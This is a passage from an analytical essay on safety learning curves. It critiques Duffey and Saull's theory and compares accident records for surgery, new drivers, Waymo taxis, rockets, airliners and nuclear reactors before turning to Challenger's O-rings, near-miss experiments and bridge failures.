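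Duffey and Saull then added up experience in order of the ships' ages rather than the dates of the wrecks. A ship that sank young in 1860 therefore came earlier on the graph than one that sank old in 1850. Such a curve would slope downwards even if sailors had learned nothing since 1800. They acknowledge that the curve does not show how long the average ship lasted, but still treat it as evidence of learning.

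Their graph of airline crashes has a similar problem. It plots each airline's fatal accident rate between 1970 and 2000 against the hours that airline had flown. An airline with one crash in 100,000 hours has ten times the rate of an airline with one crash in a million hours, so the two points lie on a falling line even if neither airline improved. Duffey and Saull (2006) note in *Learning Curves in Control Rooms* that when accidents are rare, dividing accidents by experience in this way gives the same answer as their theory does with negligible learning.

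### When use grows faster than people learn

The number of accidents can rise even while the accident rate falls, because the number also depends on how much people use the technology. If yearly use doubles every year, then after a while cumulative experience also doubles every year. If the accident rate falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative experience, each year then brings 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times as many accidents as the year before.

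The table below describes an imaginary technology that people have used a million times before year 1. In year 1, it has 100 accidents per million uses. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rate changes only at the start of each year. The last two columns use Duffey and Saull's formula with the same starting rate, a minimum of 10 accidents per million uses and a *k* of 0.2 per million uses, counting experience from the start of year 1.

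| Year | Uses (millions) | Rate on an 80% curve | Accidents on an 80% curve | Rate with a minimum | Accidents with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 160 | 84 | 167 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 | 256 | 59 | 238 |
| 4 | 8 | 51 | 410 | 32 | 258 |
| 5 | 16 | 41 | 655 | 14 | 232 |
| 6 | 32 | 33 | 1,049 | 10 | 326 |
| 7 | 64 | 26 | 1,678 | 10 | 640 |

On the 80% curve, the risk of an accident per use in year 7 is just over a quarter of what it was in year 1, but there are about 17 times as many accidents because use has grown so much. A technology can therefore become much safer to use while injuring far more people.

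If the accident rate cannot fall below a minimum, learning briefly outpaces the growth in use, and the number of accidents falls between years 4 and 5. By year 6 the rate has almost reached its minimum, so accidents then nearly double each time use doubles. Someone who looked only at the first five years might think the problem was under control.

More generally, suppose that use grows by a factor of *g* every year and the accident rate follows Wright's law. Cumulative experience eventually grows by the same factor, so the rate changes by a factor of g^(−b) and the number of accidents by

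g × g^(−b) = g^(1−b)

While use keeps growing at this pace, accidents fall only if *b* is greater than 1, which means that the accident rate must more than halve with each doubling of experience. In NIST's rule of thumb, even the best test programmes have an exponent of only 0.6. With that exponent, accidents would still grow by about 32% a year if use doubled every year. Slower growth in use makes the increase smaller but does not reverse it. On an 80% curve, if use grows by 10% a year, accidents grow by nearly 7%.

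The result changes if growth in use slows. When use stays the same from year to year, any fall in the accident rate also reduces the number of accidents. Over any period, the yearly number of accidents falls if the rate falls by a larger factor than use grows. Duffey and Skjerve (2008) give an example from drilling on fixed oil and gas platforms off Norway. Between 1996 and 2005, yearly working hours rose by about a third, from 4.7 million to 6.3 million. The injury rate fell from 31 to 9.4 per million hours, so the yearly total fell from 145 to 59.

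### Can one curve fit every technology?

Duffey and Saull's records agree partly because Duffey and Saull rescaled them. Any falling record will run from the top left of the graph to the bottom right if its values are scaled from highest to lowest and its experience from beginning to end. The records could still have differed in shape between those points, so the graph is some evidence that early gains tend to be larger, but weaker evidence that a single law governs both coal mines and heart surgery.

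The theory also seems hard to disprove. Duffey and Saull interpret a falling rate as learning and a rising one as forgetting. If the rate stays level, they conclude that people have either reached the minimum rate or failed to maintain a learning environment. These interpretations may be sensible, but together they cover every possible trend. A stricter test would fix *k* and the minimum rate in advance, then use them to predict future accidents.

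While operators gain experience, manufacturers redesign the equipment, regulators tighten the rules and rescue services improve, which could also reduce accidents. Duffey and Saull argue that redesign made no difference to shipping losses. They estimate the most likely loss rate between 1800 and 1971 at 0.86 per 1,000 ship-years, close to the modern figure of about 1, even though shipbuilders had moved from wood and sail to steel and steam. They conclude that the crew's performance matters most.

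This reply creates a new difficulty, because if the loss rate hardly changed in two centuries, experience did not reduce it either. Duffey lists shipping among the activities that show no significant learning, with a nearly constant rate of one loss per 1,000 ship-years both before 1950 and between 1972 and 1997. That is hard to reconcile with the curve for the world fleet, where the rate falls from about 8 to about 2 over almost the same years as the later period. The older figure is also doubtful, since calculating an ordinary loss rate requires knowing how many ships were afloat.

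The Norwegian injuries did fall, but experience may not have been the reason. The drilling crews worked roughly the same number of hours each year, so their cumulative experience grew steadily over time, and anything else that improved steadily over that decade would fit the fall just as well. The data also do not fit Wright's law, under which every doubling of experience brings the same percentage fall. Between 1997 and 1999, cumulative hours roughly doubled and the injury rate fell by 8%. By 2003, hours had slightly more than doubled again and the rate had fallen by another 42%. In 2004, the rate fell by 44% while cumulative hours grew by 16%. A sudden change in equipment, rules or reporting seems a more likely explanation for the 2004 drop than gradual learning.

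A better test would compare companies that gained experience at different speeds during the same years. If the companies with more experience improved faster, the passage of time alone could not explain the difference. Researchers can also test whether a fall could be due to chance, which is a real possibility when accidents are few. Campbell and Ott's method estimates a rate that can fall or stay level but never rise, then tests whether a constant rate could plausibly have produced the same record. It can't distinguish a fall caused by learning from one caused by a new regulation.

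Duffey and Saull's forecasts suit mature technologies better than new ones. In their 2006 paper, they assume that the system and the speed of learning will stay the same, and Duffey expects the rate of human error to follow the learning curve "unless dramatic technology shifts occur". Such shifts are common in a technology's early years.

### What the averages leave out

The choice of what to count can create or hide a learning curve. Duffey and Saull put accidents to British merchant ships and fishing boats between 1994 and 2004 on a single curve. The merchant ships had higher accident rates and appear near the beginning, while the fishing boats are further along, where the curve has levelled off. However, there were about ten times as many fishing boats, so together they accumulated years afloat about ten times as fast. Both counts of years afloat also began in 1994, although people had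 been fishing and trading by sea for centuries. The curve may therefore mainly show a difference between two kinds of vessel.

An industry can greatly reduce minor injuries without reducing serious accidents nearly as much. In one set of workplace injury figures from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), total cases fell by 45%, but cases serious enough to make someone miss a day of work fell by only 11.4%. The injury rate in Norwegian offshore drilling had halved by 2003, but the regulator reported no clear trend in overall risk that year because it also tracked serious injuries and signs of a possible major accident.

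Comparisons between activities are even less reliable. Dekker's *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* points out that counting errors can "prove" that physicians are 7,500 times less safe than gun owners. The comparison is misleading because doctors spend their days treating people who are already ill, while most guns are rarely used.

Early records are also often incomplete, because nobody has yet decided what staff should report. Suppose 100 accidents happen in a technology's first year and staff report 30. Five years later, with the same amount of use, 60 happen and staff report 42. The true rate has fallen by 40%, but the recorded rate has risen by 40%. The recorded rate can also fall while the true rate rises, if staff become less willing to report accidents, for example because managers punish them for it. Deaths and sunken ships are hard to conceal, so records of them are more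 reliable than the records of near misses and minor injuries that Duffey and Saull also used.

Finally, the average accident rate can fall even if beginners are no safer. Suppose that beginners have five accidents per 1,000 uses and experienced users have one. If the share of beginners drops from half of all users to a tenth, the average falls from three to 1.4, although beginners are in as much danger as before. When use of a technology is growing fast, the share of beginners stays high, which keeps the average up even if everyone learns quickly.

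Duffey regards a system as a collection of individuals and expects both to follow the same learning curve. Yet he reports that individual surgeons improve with practice while medical errors overall show no significant decline. He blames working habits, fear of legal action and confidentiality rules that prevent doctors from discussing their mistakes openly. The steady arrival of new doctors may be another reason, because each has to gain experience that older colleagues already have.

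## Why do some technologies become safe sooner than others?

How quickly a technology becomes safe depends partly on who has to learn. Each new surgeon or driver has to start from the beginning, but an airline that buys a new jet gets a machine whose makers have already corrected many of the faults that other airlines' crashes exposed. The six records cover individual people, a fleet of machines running the same software, and whole industries. They measure exposure in different units, so nobody can rank them by a single rate, but they suggest why some improved faster than others.

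### Surgeons and new drivers

In the late 1980s surgeons began to remove gallbladders through a few small cuts, guiding long instruments by a camera's picture on a screen. Gibbs and Auerbach report in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, a review for a US health agency, that surgeons took up this keyhole method rapidly, although nobody had yet shown that it was safe. The surgeon has to judge depth from a flat picture and never touches the tissue by hand. One serious mistake is injuring the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut.

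Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied 55 surgeons who performed 8,839 keyhole gallbladder removals. Thirteen of the surgeons caused a total of 15 bile duct injuries. About 90% of the injuries happened in a surgeon's first 30 operations, although those early operations made up less than a fifth of the total. The statistical model put the risk of injury at 1.7% for a surgeon's first operation and 0.17% for the 50th. If the risk followed Wright's law, it would fall by about a third with each doubling of experience.

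Fifteen injuries are too few for precise estimates, but a Belgian survey that Gibbs and Auerbach cite also found that the injury rate fell with experience. Surgeons there injured the bile duct in 1.3% of operations before they had done 50 and in 0.35% afterwards, though some still injured it after more than 100 operations.

Experience of other operations helped surgeons surprisingly little with keyhole surgery, and their competence seems to be largely specific to each operation. In one study that Gibbs and Auerbach review, fully qualified surgeons learning the keyhole method had about as many complications as surgeons finishing their training, who had operated far less and had taken on more difficult patients. Keyhole skills did not transfer well either. Surgeons needed 15 to 20 operations to become proficient at keyhole gallbladder surgery, and those who moved on to a keyhole treatment for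 acid reflux then needed another 25 to 30.

New drivers also improve quickly, but only after their risk has jumped. Medical Xpress' *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license* (2018) describes a study led by the US National Institutes of Health, in which teenagers were eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in their first three months with a licence as in their last three months on a learner's permit. Learners usually have an adult beside them, so the jump reflects the loss of supervision as well as inexperience.

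Mayhew, Simpson and Pak, in *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months*, counted crashes month by month and found that the rate fell most steeply in the first six months. The decline looks gentler in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*. Drivers licensed at 16 had 26.0 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first two months and 129.7 in the first twelve, so the monthly rate fell by a fifth, from 13 in the first two months to 10.4 over the next ten. For drivers licensed at 18, the monthly rate fell by nearly a third, from 20.3 to 13.9.

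These rates are per driver, not per mile. If new drivers drive further as they gain confidence, the risk per mile falls faster than these rates do. TRL, a British transport research organisation, suggests that the first 1,000 miles after the test may matter most.

Growing up is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. The drivers licensed at 18 crashed more often than those licensed at 16, perhaps partly because they had spent the least time as learners, 160 days on average. The AAA Foundation's *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics During the Early Months* (2011) notes that studies around the world have found that crashes fall sharply over the first 6 to 18 months, whatever the starting age. Researchers still knew little about what the drivers had learned.

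### Driverless taxis

A company that runs driverless taxis can install the same software in all its cars, so it does not have to train each one separately. Waymo, one such company, has published the most detailed crash record. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers trips up to January 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, on similar roads and in similar vehicles. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 96% fewer intersection crashes with other vehicles that injured anyone.

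Waymo employees wrote the paper. Its result depends on how they estimated human drivers' crash rates, since people don't report every minor crash. The figure for serious injuries is also rough, because Waymo's cars were in only a few crashes that caused them.

The published record does not show a steep learning curve on public roads. In an earlier Waymo paper, covering 7.1 million miles, the rate of injury crashes was already about 80% below the human rate. Much of the learning probably happened earlier, in simulation and in millions of miles with a trained employee ready to take over. Waymo also added difficult conditions gradually. It first offered driverless rides to the public in 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix with wide streets and mostly dry weather. Paid driverless service across San Francisco followed in 2023, and later Los Angeles and Austin. Ordinary passengers could not ride on motorways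 until late 2025. In a new area, Waymo typically drove with an employee at the wheel first, then carried only its own staff, and then admitted the public. A level crash rate may therefore hide some improvement, because the conditions were getting harder.

Shared software spreads faults as well as corrections. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other as it was being towed at an odd angle. The software in both cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. A second human driver might not have repeated the first one's mistake. But Waymo had corrected the software in its whole fleet about a month later, whereas a driving school can't correct a mistake in all the drivers it has taught.

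A correction can also fail. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses, and that they kept doing so after an update meant to prevent it.

### New rockets

Rocket makers get far fewer trials. A 2006 count in The Space Review found that 25 rocket families succeeded on their first attempt to reach orbit, two partly succeeded and 21 failed. Another contributor to The Space Review objected that it was unfair to judge modern rockets by the first years of the space age, when essentially nobody knew how to build one. But newer designs have done only somewhat better. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) reports that half of the new rockets introduced since 1990 had failed on their first flight. Three of the ten introduced since 2000 had failed, although ten flights are too few to establish a trend.

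Most launches use rockets that have flown before, and these fail much less often than new ones. Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* counts eight failures in 259 attempts to reach orbit, or about 3%. One of the eight was the first flight of KAIROS, a small Japanese rocket. The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, finds that future launches are likely to be more reliable for families of rockets with more experience.

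Learning explains only part of the difference. Rocket designs that keep failing soon lose their customers, so most later flights use designs that were better from the start. To separate this effect from learning, researchers would have to follow each design from flight to flight and account for those that stopped flying.

Engineers have also been too optimistic about first flights. They usually estimate the risk by combining the failure probabilities of a rocket's parts. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, a NASA paper, explains that these estimates typically describe a mature rocket, from which testing and flights have already removed many faults. New rockets have therefore failed much more often than predicted. The paper's method instead starts from the record of earlier new rockets.

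### Four generations of jet airliner

Airlines have the largest record of the six. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts 35.2 million flights in 2025 and sorts jets into four generations by technology. The rates below are each generation's latest ten-year averages per million flights. A hull loss is an accident that leaves an aircraft beyond economic repair.

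| Generation | In service from | New technology | Fatal accidents | Hull losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and computerised navigation | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers between the pilot's controls and the aircraft's control surfaces | 0.04 | 0.10 |

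The fatal accident rate in the last row is about 60 times lower than in the first, but the comparison overstates the effect of newer aircraft. Airbus stops calculating a rate when a generation makes too few flights, so the first figure dates from around 1980 and the last from 2025. Between those dates, crew training and regulation also improved, and airlines learned to manage safety more systematically.

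It is fairer to compare the two generations still flying in large numbers. Over the same ten years, fourth-generation jets had less than a third of the third generation's fatal accident rate. But the older jets may have flown for different airlines and into more difficult airports. Airbus has an interest in the result, because its aircraft made 79% of the fourth-generation flights in 2025.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) uses slightly different definitions but finds the same direction of change. Between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, the fatal accident rate fell by 60% while departures rose by 22%, so the number of fatal accidents roughly halved. In most growing technologies, the accident rate does not fall fast enough to offset the rise in use. Both companies leave out the Boeing 787 that crashed in India in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators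 had not yet classified the accident. Including it would add less than 0.01 to the fourth generation's rate.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The world's commercial nuclear reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, a study of how the nuclear industry learns, lists three major accidents in that time, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 6,700 reactor-years, but three accidents are too few to produce a reliable learning curve.

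Economists have therefore studied less serious events. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) examines unplanned shutdowns at 47 American reactors before and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Most of these shutdowns began with a *scram*, in which control rods rapidly enter the core and stop the reaction. A scram protects the reactor, but at high power it also puts great stress on the equipment and could cause further failures.

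The simplest measure would be the number of shutdowns per year. However, a reactor that stands idle for half the year can't shut down unexpectedly during that time, and American reactors spent longer out of service after the accident. David and colleagues therefore divided the record into 5,349 periods of continuous running and estimated the risk of an unplanned shutdown at each moment while the reactor was running:

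h(t) = h_0(t)·e^(a + bx)

Here *t* is the time since the reactor last started, and *h_0(t)* is the pattern of risk over time that all reactors share. The number *a* is specific to each reactor in each period of years, and *x* stands for other influences, such as the time since refuelling. When operators stopped a reactor for planned maintenance, that run counted as free of unplanned shutdowns up to that point.

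The average risk was 20% lower in 1980–1985 than in 1976–1979, and 49% lower in 1986–1991. Reactors ran an average of 26 days between shutdowns of any kind in the first period and 53 days in the last.

David and colleagues doubt that ordinary practice explains this. On a learning curve, the largest gains come early, but the larger fall came when most reactors were well into their second decade. Reforms after the accident fit the timing better. The power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share operating experience, while the government regulator increased its inspections and later closed several plants for years. The number of full-scale control room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. These changes took years to complete, which could explain the delay.

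The improvement was also greatest at the plants that had performed worst. Among the 15 with the highest initial risk, 12 improved by more than chance would explain, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. Inspectors probably concentrated on the bad plants, but some plants may have looked bad in the 1970s only because they had been unlucky, and would have moved back towards the average anyway. David and colleagues reply that the lucky plants should then have become worse, but they stayed about the same. This does not rule out luck, because if every plant was improving, a lucky plant's return to the average could have cancelled its improvement. But luck cannot explain why the average for all 47 fell by half.

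A reactor with fewer unplanned shutdowns does not necessarily have a lower risk of disaster. Before 1979, the reactor with the lowest estimated risk of an unplanned shutdown was Three Mile Island Unit 1. It had the same cooling valve flaw that played a major part in the 1979 accident at Unit 2.

### The six records side by side

| Technology | Exposure measured in | Higher or earlier rate | Lower or later rate | Main difficulty |
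|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyhole gallbladder surgery | Operations by one surgeon | 1.7% risk of bile duct injury at the first | 0.17% at the 50th | Only 15 injuries |
| New drivers, licensed at 16 | Months since licensing | 13 crashes a month per 1,000 drivers in months 1–2 | 10.4 in months 3–12 | Miles driven are unknown |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | Miles with nobody at the wheel | Human drivers' rate | About 85% fewer serious-injury crashes | Compares cars with people, not early with late |
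| Orbital rockets | Launches | 21 of 48 families failed on their first attempt | 8 of 259 launches failed in 2024 | Different designs and decades |
| Jet airliners | Flights | 2.45 fatal accidents per million, generation 1 | 0.04 per million, generation 4 | Averages come from different decades |
| American nuclear reactors | Time running between shutdowns | Risk of unplanned shutdown in 1976–1979, set at 1 | 0.51 in 1986–1991 | Shutdowns are not accidents |

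### What sets the speed of learning

People cannot correct a fault until it appears, and rare faults appear only after many trials. Suppose a fault causes one accident per million flights. If every airliner had it, the world's airlines would have about 35 such accidents a year. An aircraft type that makes 100,000 flights a year would have about one every ten years, and a rocket that flies ten times a year would probably never have one. Rocket makers can learn from a few flights only because faults in new rockets are so common.

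More trials help only if people find out soon enough how each one turned out. A rocket's owners usually know within minutes that it has failed, but surgeons may not discover a bile duct injury until the patient has gone home. The fatigue cracks that tore open a Boeing 737 over Hawaii in 1988 had taken years to grow. Until a fault is discovered, manufacturers may keep building it into new machines. If production doubles every year, a fault that takes ten years to appear will by then be in about a thousand times as many machines.

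To learn from a failure, the learner must also survive it, financially as well as physically. A surgeon who injures a patient can operate more carefully the next day, and most new drivers survive their first crash. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008, and by then the company had almost run out of money. Many other rocket companies have closed after fewer attempts. A severe nuclear accident can turn a country against the technology, as Fukushima did in Germany, which has since closed all its reactors. Pilots who die in a crash can't explain what went wrong, so airliners carry flight recorders.

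Someone then has to find the cause and tell the people who need to know. Three of the four failures that combined at Three Mile Island had happened before, but the industry had not made full use of the lessons. In aviation, independent investigators normally publish their findings, and regulators can order every airline to make a repair. Even this system can be slow. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that the airlines' trade association was worried that late investigations were holding back improvements.

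Sharing does not make everyone equally good. After the nuclear reforms, the worst reactor in David and colleagues' sample still had more than eight times the best one's risk of an unplanned shutdown. Reactors on the same site with the same owner usually performed alike, while similar reactors with different owners could perform very differently. They suggest that management matters. They also point out that even where reactors were identical, different firms designed and built the rest of each plant, so the quality and reliability of these one-off installations may have varied.

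### Do organisations learn more from failure or from success?

In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan used accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines between 1983 and 1997 to test whether airlines learned more from troubles with similar causes or different ones. Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. One might expect the opposite, since repetition helps people who are practising a skill.

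Airlines may learn more from events with varied causes because an airline with a run of similar events can settle for a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot, whereas varied causes force it to look harder. Perrow complained that accident investigators also settle for such answers. But the benefit of varied causes appeared mainly in specialist airlines. Airlines with a broader business learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology, perhaps because their own operations were already so varied that mixed evidence was hard to interpret.

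Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared how much organisations in the orbital launch industry learned from failures and from successes. To separate the two effects, they counted each organisation's past successes and failures separately, instead of adding up all launches as an ordinary learning curve does. They then tested how well each count predicted the outcome of later launches. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly.

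Madsen and Desai found that launch companies learned more from failures than from successes. This makes sense, because a successful launch shows that nothing fatal went wrong that day, but not how close the rocket came to failing. After a failure, engineers stop launching and search for the cause, often with extra money and everyone's attention. The result may therefore depend as much on the investigation as on the failure itself. An organisation that investigated its successes as thoroughly might learn more from them than the launch companies did.

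The result also somewhat overstates the benefit of failure. Organisations that failed and learned little may have left the industry, and those that stayed may have improved because their bad luck ended. Madsen and Desai's statistical controls can reduce these problems but cannot match an experiment in which companies fail at random. Airlines and nuclear operators also could not let more machines fail, as the launch industry did, so they have to learn from incidents in which nobody died.

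### Downer on stable designs

John Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) offers a more specific explanation of why airliners became so reliable. Regulators expect the most critical systems in an airliner to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. No practical test lasts that long, and tests can rest on false beliefs, as de Havilland's did. Airliners nevertheless seem to come close to this standard, which is the puzzle Downer begins with.

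Downer argues that manufacturers rely more on the service history of earlier aircraft than on tests. Each epistemic accident lets engineers correct a false belief, but the correction helps with the next aircraft only if that aircraft works in much the same way. Manufacturers therefore change their designs slowly, so that most of what they learned from the old aircraft still applies to the new one. For example, they used carbon-fibre composites in smaller parts of airliners for decades before Boeing built most of the 787's structure from them.

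Concorde differed from other airliners in shape, speed and engines, so engineers could learn less about it from their service history, and it made fewer than 100,000 flights of its own. It had an excellent safety record until July 2000, when one crash gave it one of the worst fatal accident rates of any jet airliner. Military aircraft also use more new technology than airliners and crash more often, although they do more dangerous work as well.

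Downer thinks nuclear power cannot learn to be safe the way the airlines did, because reactors are few and varied and the public would not accept as many accidents as aviation needed. He concludes that experts cannot know reactors to be as reliable as official calculations claim. Unplanned shutdowns in America halved, which is some evidence that an industry can learn from smaller events, but the twin reactor at Three Mile Island had very few such shutdowns and still contained the dangerous valve.

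The strongest reply to Downer is that newer generations of aircraft have much lower accident rates than older ones. If reliability came mainly from leaving designs alone, the longest-serving designs should be the safest. Airbus calculates that the rate of fatal crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground was 87% lower in the third generation than in the second, and credits better navigation displays and ground warnings. The fourth generation made a large design change by adding computers that stop the pilot from steering the aircraft outside safe limits, and its rate of fatal crashes from loss of control was 91% lower than the third generation's. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, fourth-generation aircraft had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the ten years to 2025.

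A design can look more stable than it is. The Boeing 737 MAX descended from an aircraft that first flew in 1967, and airlines valued it partly because their 737 pilots needed little retraining. But Boeing had added software that could push the nose down repeatedly based on readings from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Decades of earlier 737 flights had made the aircraft easier to trust, even though none of them had tested the new software.

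Downer can answer much of this. Engineers who designed ground warnings were using service history, because crashes into mountains had been killing passengers for decades. They also kept the familiar wings, fuselage and engine layout while they changed the cockpit. The 737 MAX fits his view that old evidence becomes less reliable when a design changes, even if the change looks small. But his theory then needs a way to tell in advance which changes will leave the old evidence valid, because anyone can say after a crash that the change was too large.

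The early years of each generation would be a better test. If Downer is right, a generation with a major innovation should at first have a worse safety record than a mature design flying at the same time, and later a better one. Airbus's chart doesn't show whether this happened, because its first point for each generation averages ten years of service. The A320, which began the fourth generation in 1988, fits this pattern. The crash near Strasbourg in January 1992 was its third fatal accident in less than four years, but its generation now has the lowest fatal accident rate of the four.

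## When does experience mislead?

Experience misleads people when they conclude more from it than it supports, or keep relying on it after something important has changed. A team may decide that a fault is harmless because it has not yet caused an accident. Engineers may apply a rule to a structure much larger than the ones they learned it from. A manufacturer may present a changed machine as a familiar one, and an organisation may forget what it once knew. These mistakes are hard for the people involved to notice because their good record is usually real.

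### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint.

The shuttle's joint seemed well proven because the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had adapted it from the Titan III, a very reliable rocket. But the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found important differences. In the Titan, tightly fitting insulation shielded the O-ring from the main force of the gas, whereas the shuttle's O-rings had only putty in front of them and had to take that force. In a 1977 test, the shuttle's joint also opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close.

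Nobody expected hot gas to reach the O-rings in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but it first did so on a flight in November 1981, eroding one ring by 0.053 inches. It damaged two rings on another flight in February 1984. NASA approved the next launch because Thiokol, which made the boosters, had calculated that the gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and had shown in the laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of 0.005 inches.

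That calculation assumed that the damaged ring would seal the joint. On a flight in April 1985, one ring never sealed, and gas eroded it by 0.171 inches. The second ring held, but it was damaged too. NASA's booster manager placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, a formal flag for a serious problem, then waived it for every later flight. He and his colleagues had concluded that the pre-launch leak test was too weak to catch a ring that could not seal, and that a stronger test would catch one.

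The leak test blew holes in the putty that could let hot gas reach the rings. As engineers raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints in two stages, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a five-step sequence that repeated from launch to launch. Engineers found damage that might be a sign of danger, officially acknowledged the danger, analysed it, and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew and came back. When they next found damage, they compared it with what they had accepted last time instead of with the original expectation that the rings would stay untouched. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm because no disaster has followed.

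The Commission thought that managers had knowingly gambled, and one member, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan also expected to find misconduct. She changed her mind after 13 months, when she found that the three supposed rule violations she had chosen to study had all followed NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed exception that NASA granted after an extra review. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier assessments that found the seals acceptable.

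Vaughan perhaps makes the warnings sound too routine. She points out that in 1977 the NASA engineer Leon Ray said it was unacceptable to leave the joint's design unchanged, but did not call the design itself unacceptable. But in January 1979, Ray drafted another memo that called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Vaughan also explains that "catastrophe" was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts, so the word caused little alarm when the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly used it in July 1985. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear", which was his own wording rather than an official term. Some engineers seem to have been afraid of the joint and still agreed to fly while they worked on a repair.

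Senior officials saw little of this argument. Engineers at the lowest level of review spent days debating thick packs of charts, but at the top level the discussion took ten minutes and covered two pages. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, because the organisation's structure kept people from seeing how serious the problem was even when nobody was hiding it.

Earlier flights had also given warning about cold weather. The Presidential Commission's list of flights shows heat damage to the seals between booster sections on all four earlier launches with joints below 65°F. Only three of the 20 warmer launches were known to have had such damage, although one could not be checked because its boosters sank. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any previous launch. Thiokol's engineers initially advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had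 experience of, but the Commission found that the people who made the final decision never heard about this advice.

During the argument that evening, managers pointed out that one flight had suffered damage at 75°F, so cold did not seem to explain the problem. The link between cold and damage is hard to see in the damaged flights alone, but it becomes clear when one adds the undamaged flights, which all took place in warm weather.

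### What people conclude from a near miss

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether other people would also mistake luck for safety. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager was short of time, so he had skipped a review and had not investigated a possible design flaw.

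Participants read one of three endings. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a helpful position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. The second and third endings differed only by luck, yet participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

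In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a dust storm that might wreck its wheels. Those who learned that the rover had already come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive than those who had not. The experimenters had told both groups how likely the wheels were to fail, so the earlier escapes were no reason to think storms were less dangerous. They would have been a sensible reason if nobody had known the odds.

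A near miss can make people either bolder or more cautious. In later experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became less cautious when a near miss looked like a disaster that had not happened, and more cautious when it looked like one that had almost happened. An engineer could see an O-ring that has burned partway through in either way, as having done its job or as having nearly failed.

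The participants risked nothing, so the experiments cannot show how often real managers make this mistake. But they suggest that people can make it without NASA's budget, schedule or culture.

### Bridges that outgrew their rules

Even engineers who interpret their successes correctly can rely on them for designs they don't cover. In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker (1977) argued that the major bridge failures they examined had similar histories. Engineers introduced a type of bridge cautiously, then made it longer, lighter or cheaper as their confidence grew. Eventually some effect that had hardly mattered in the early bridges became large enough to destroy a new one.

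| Year | Bridge | Type | Effect that had mattered little before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee Bridge, Chester | Cast-iron girders with iron ties | Girders twisting sideways |
| 1879 | Tay Bridge, Dundee | Iron girders on tall iron piers | Wind pressure |
| 1907 | Quebec Bridge | Steel cantilever | Buckling of very large struts |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows Bridge, Washington | Suspension bridge | Movement of the deck in the wind |
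| 1970 | Milford Haven and West Gate bridges | Steel box girders | Buckling of thin plates |

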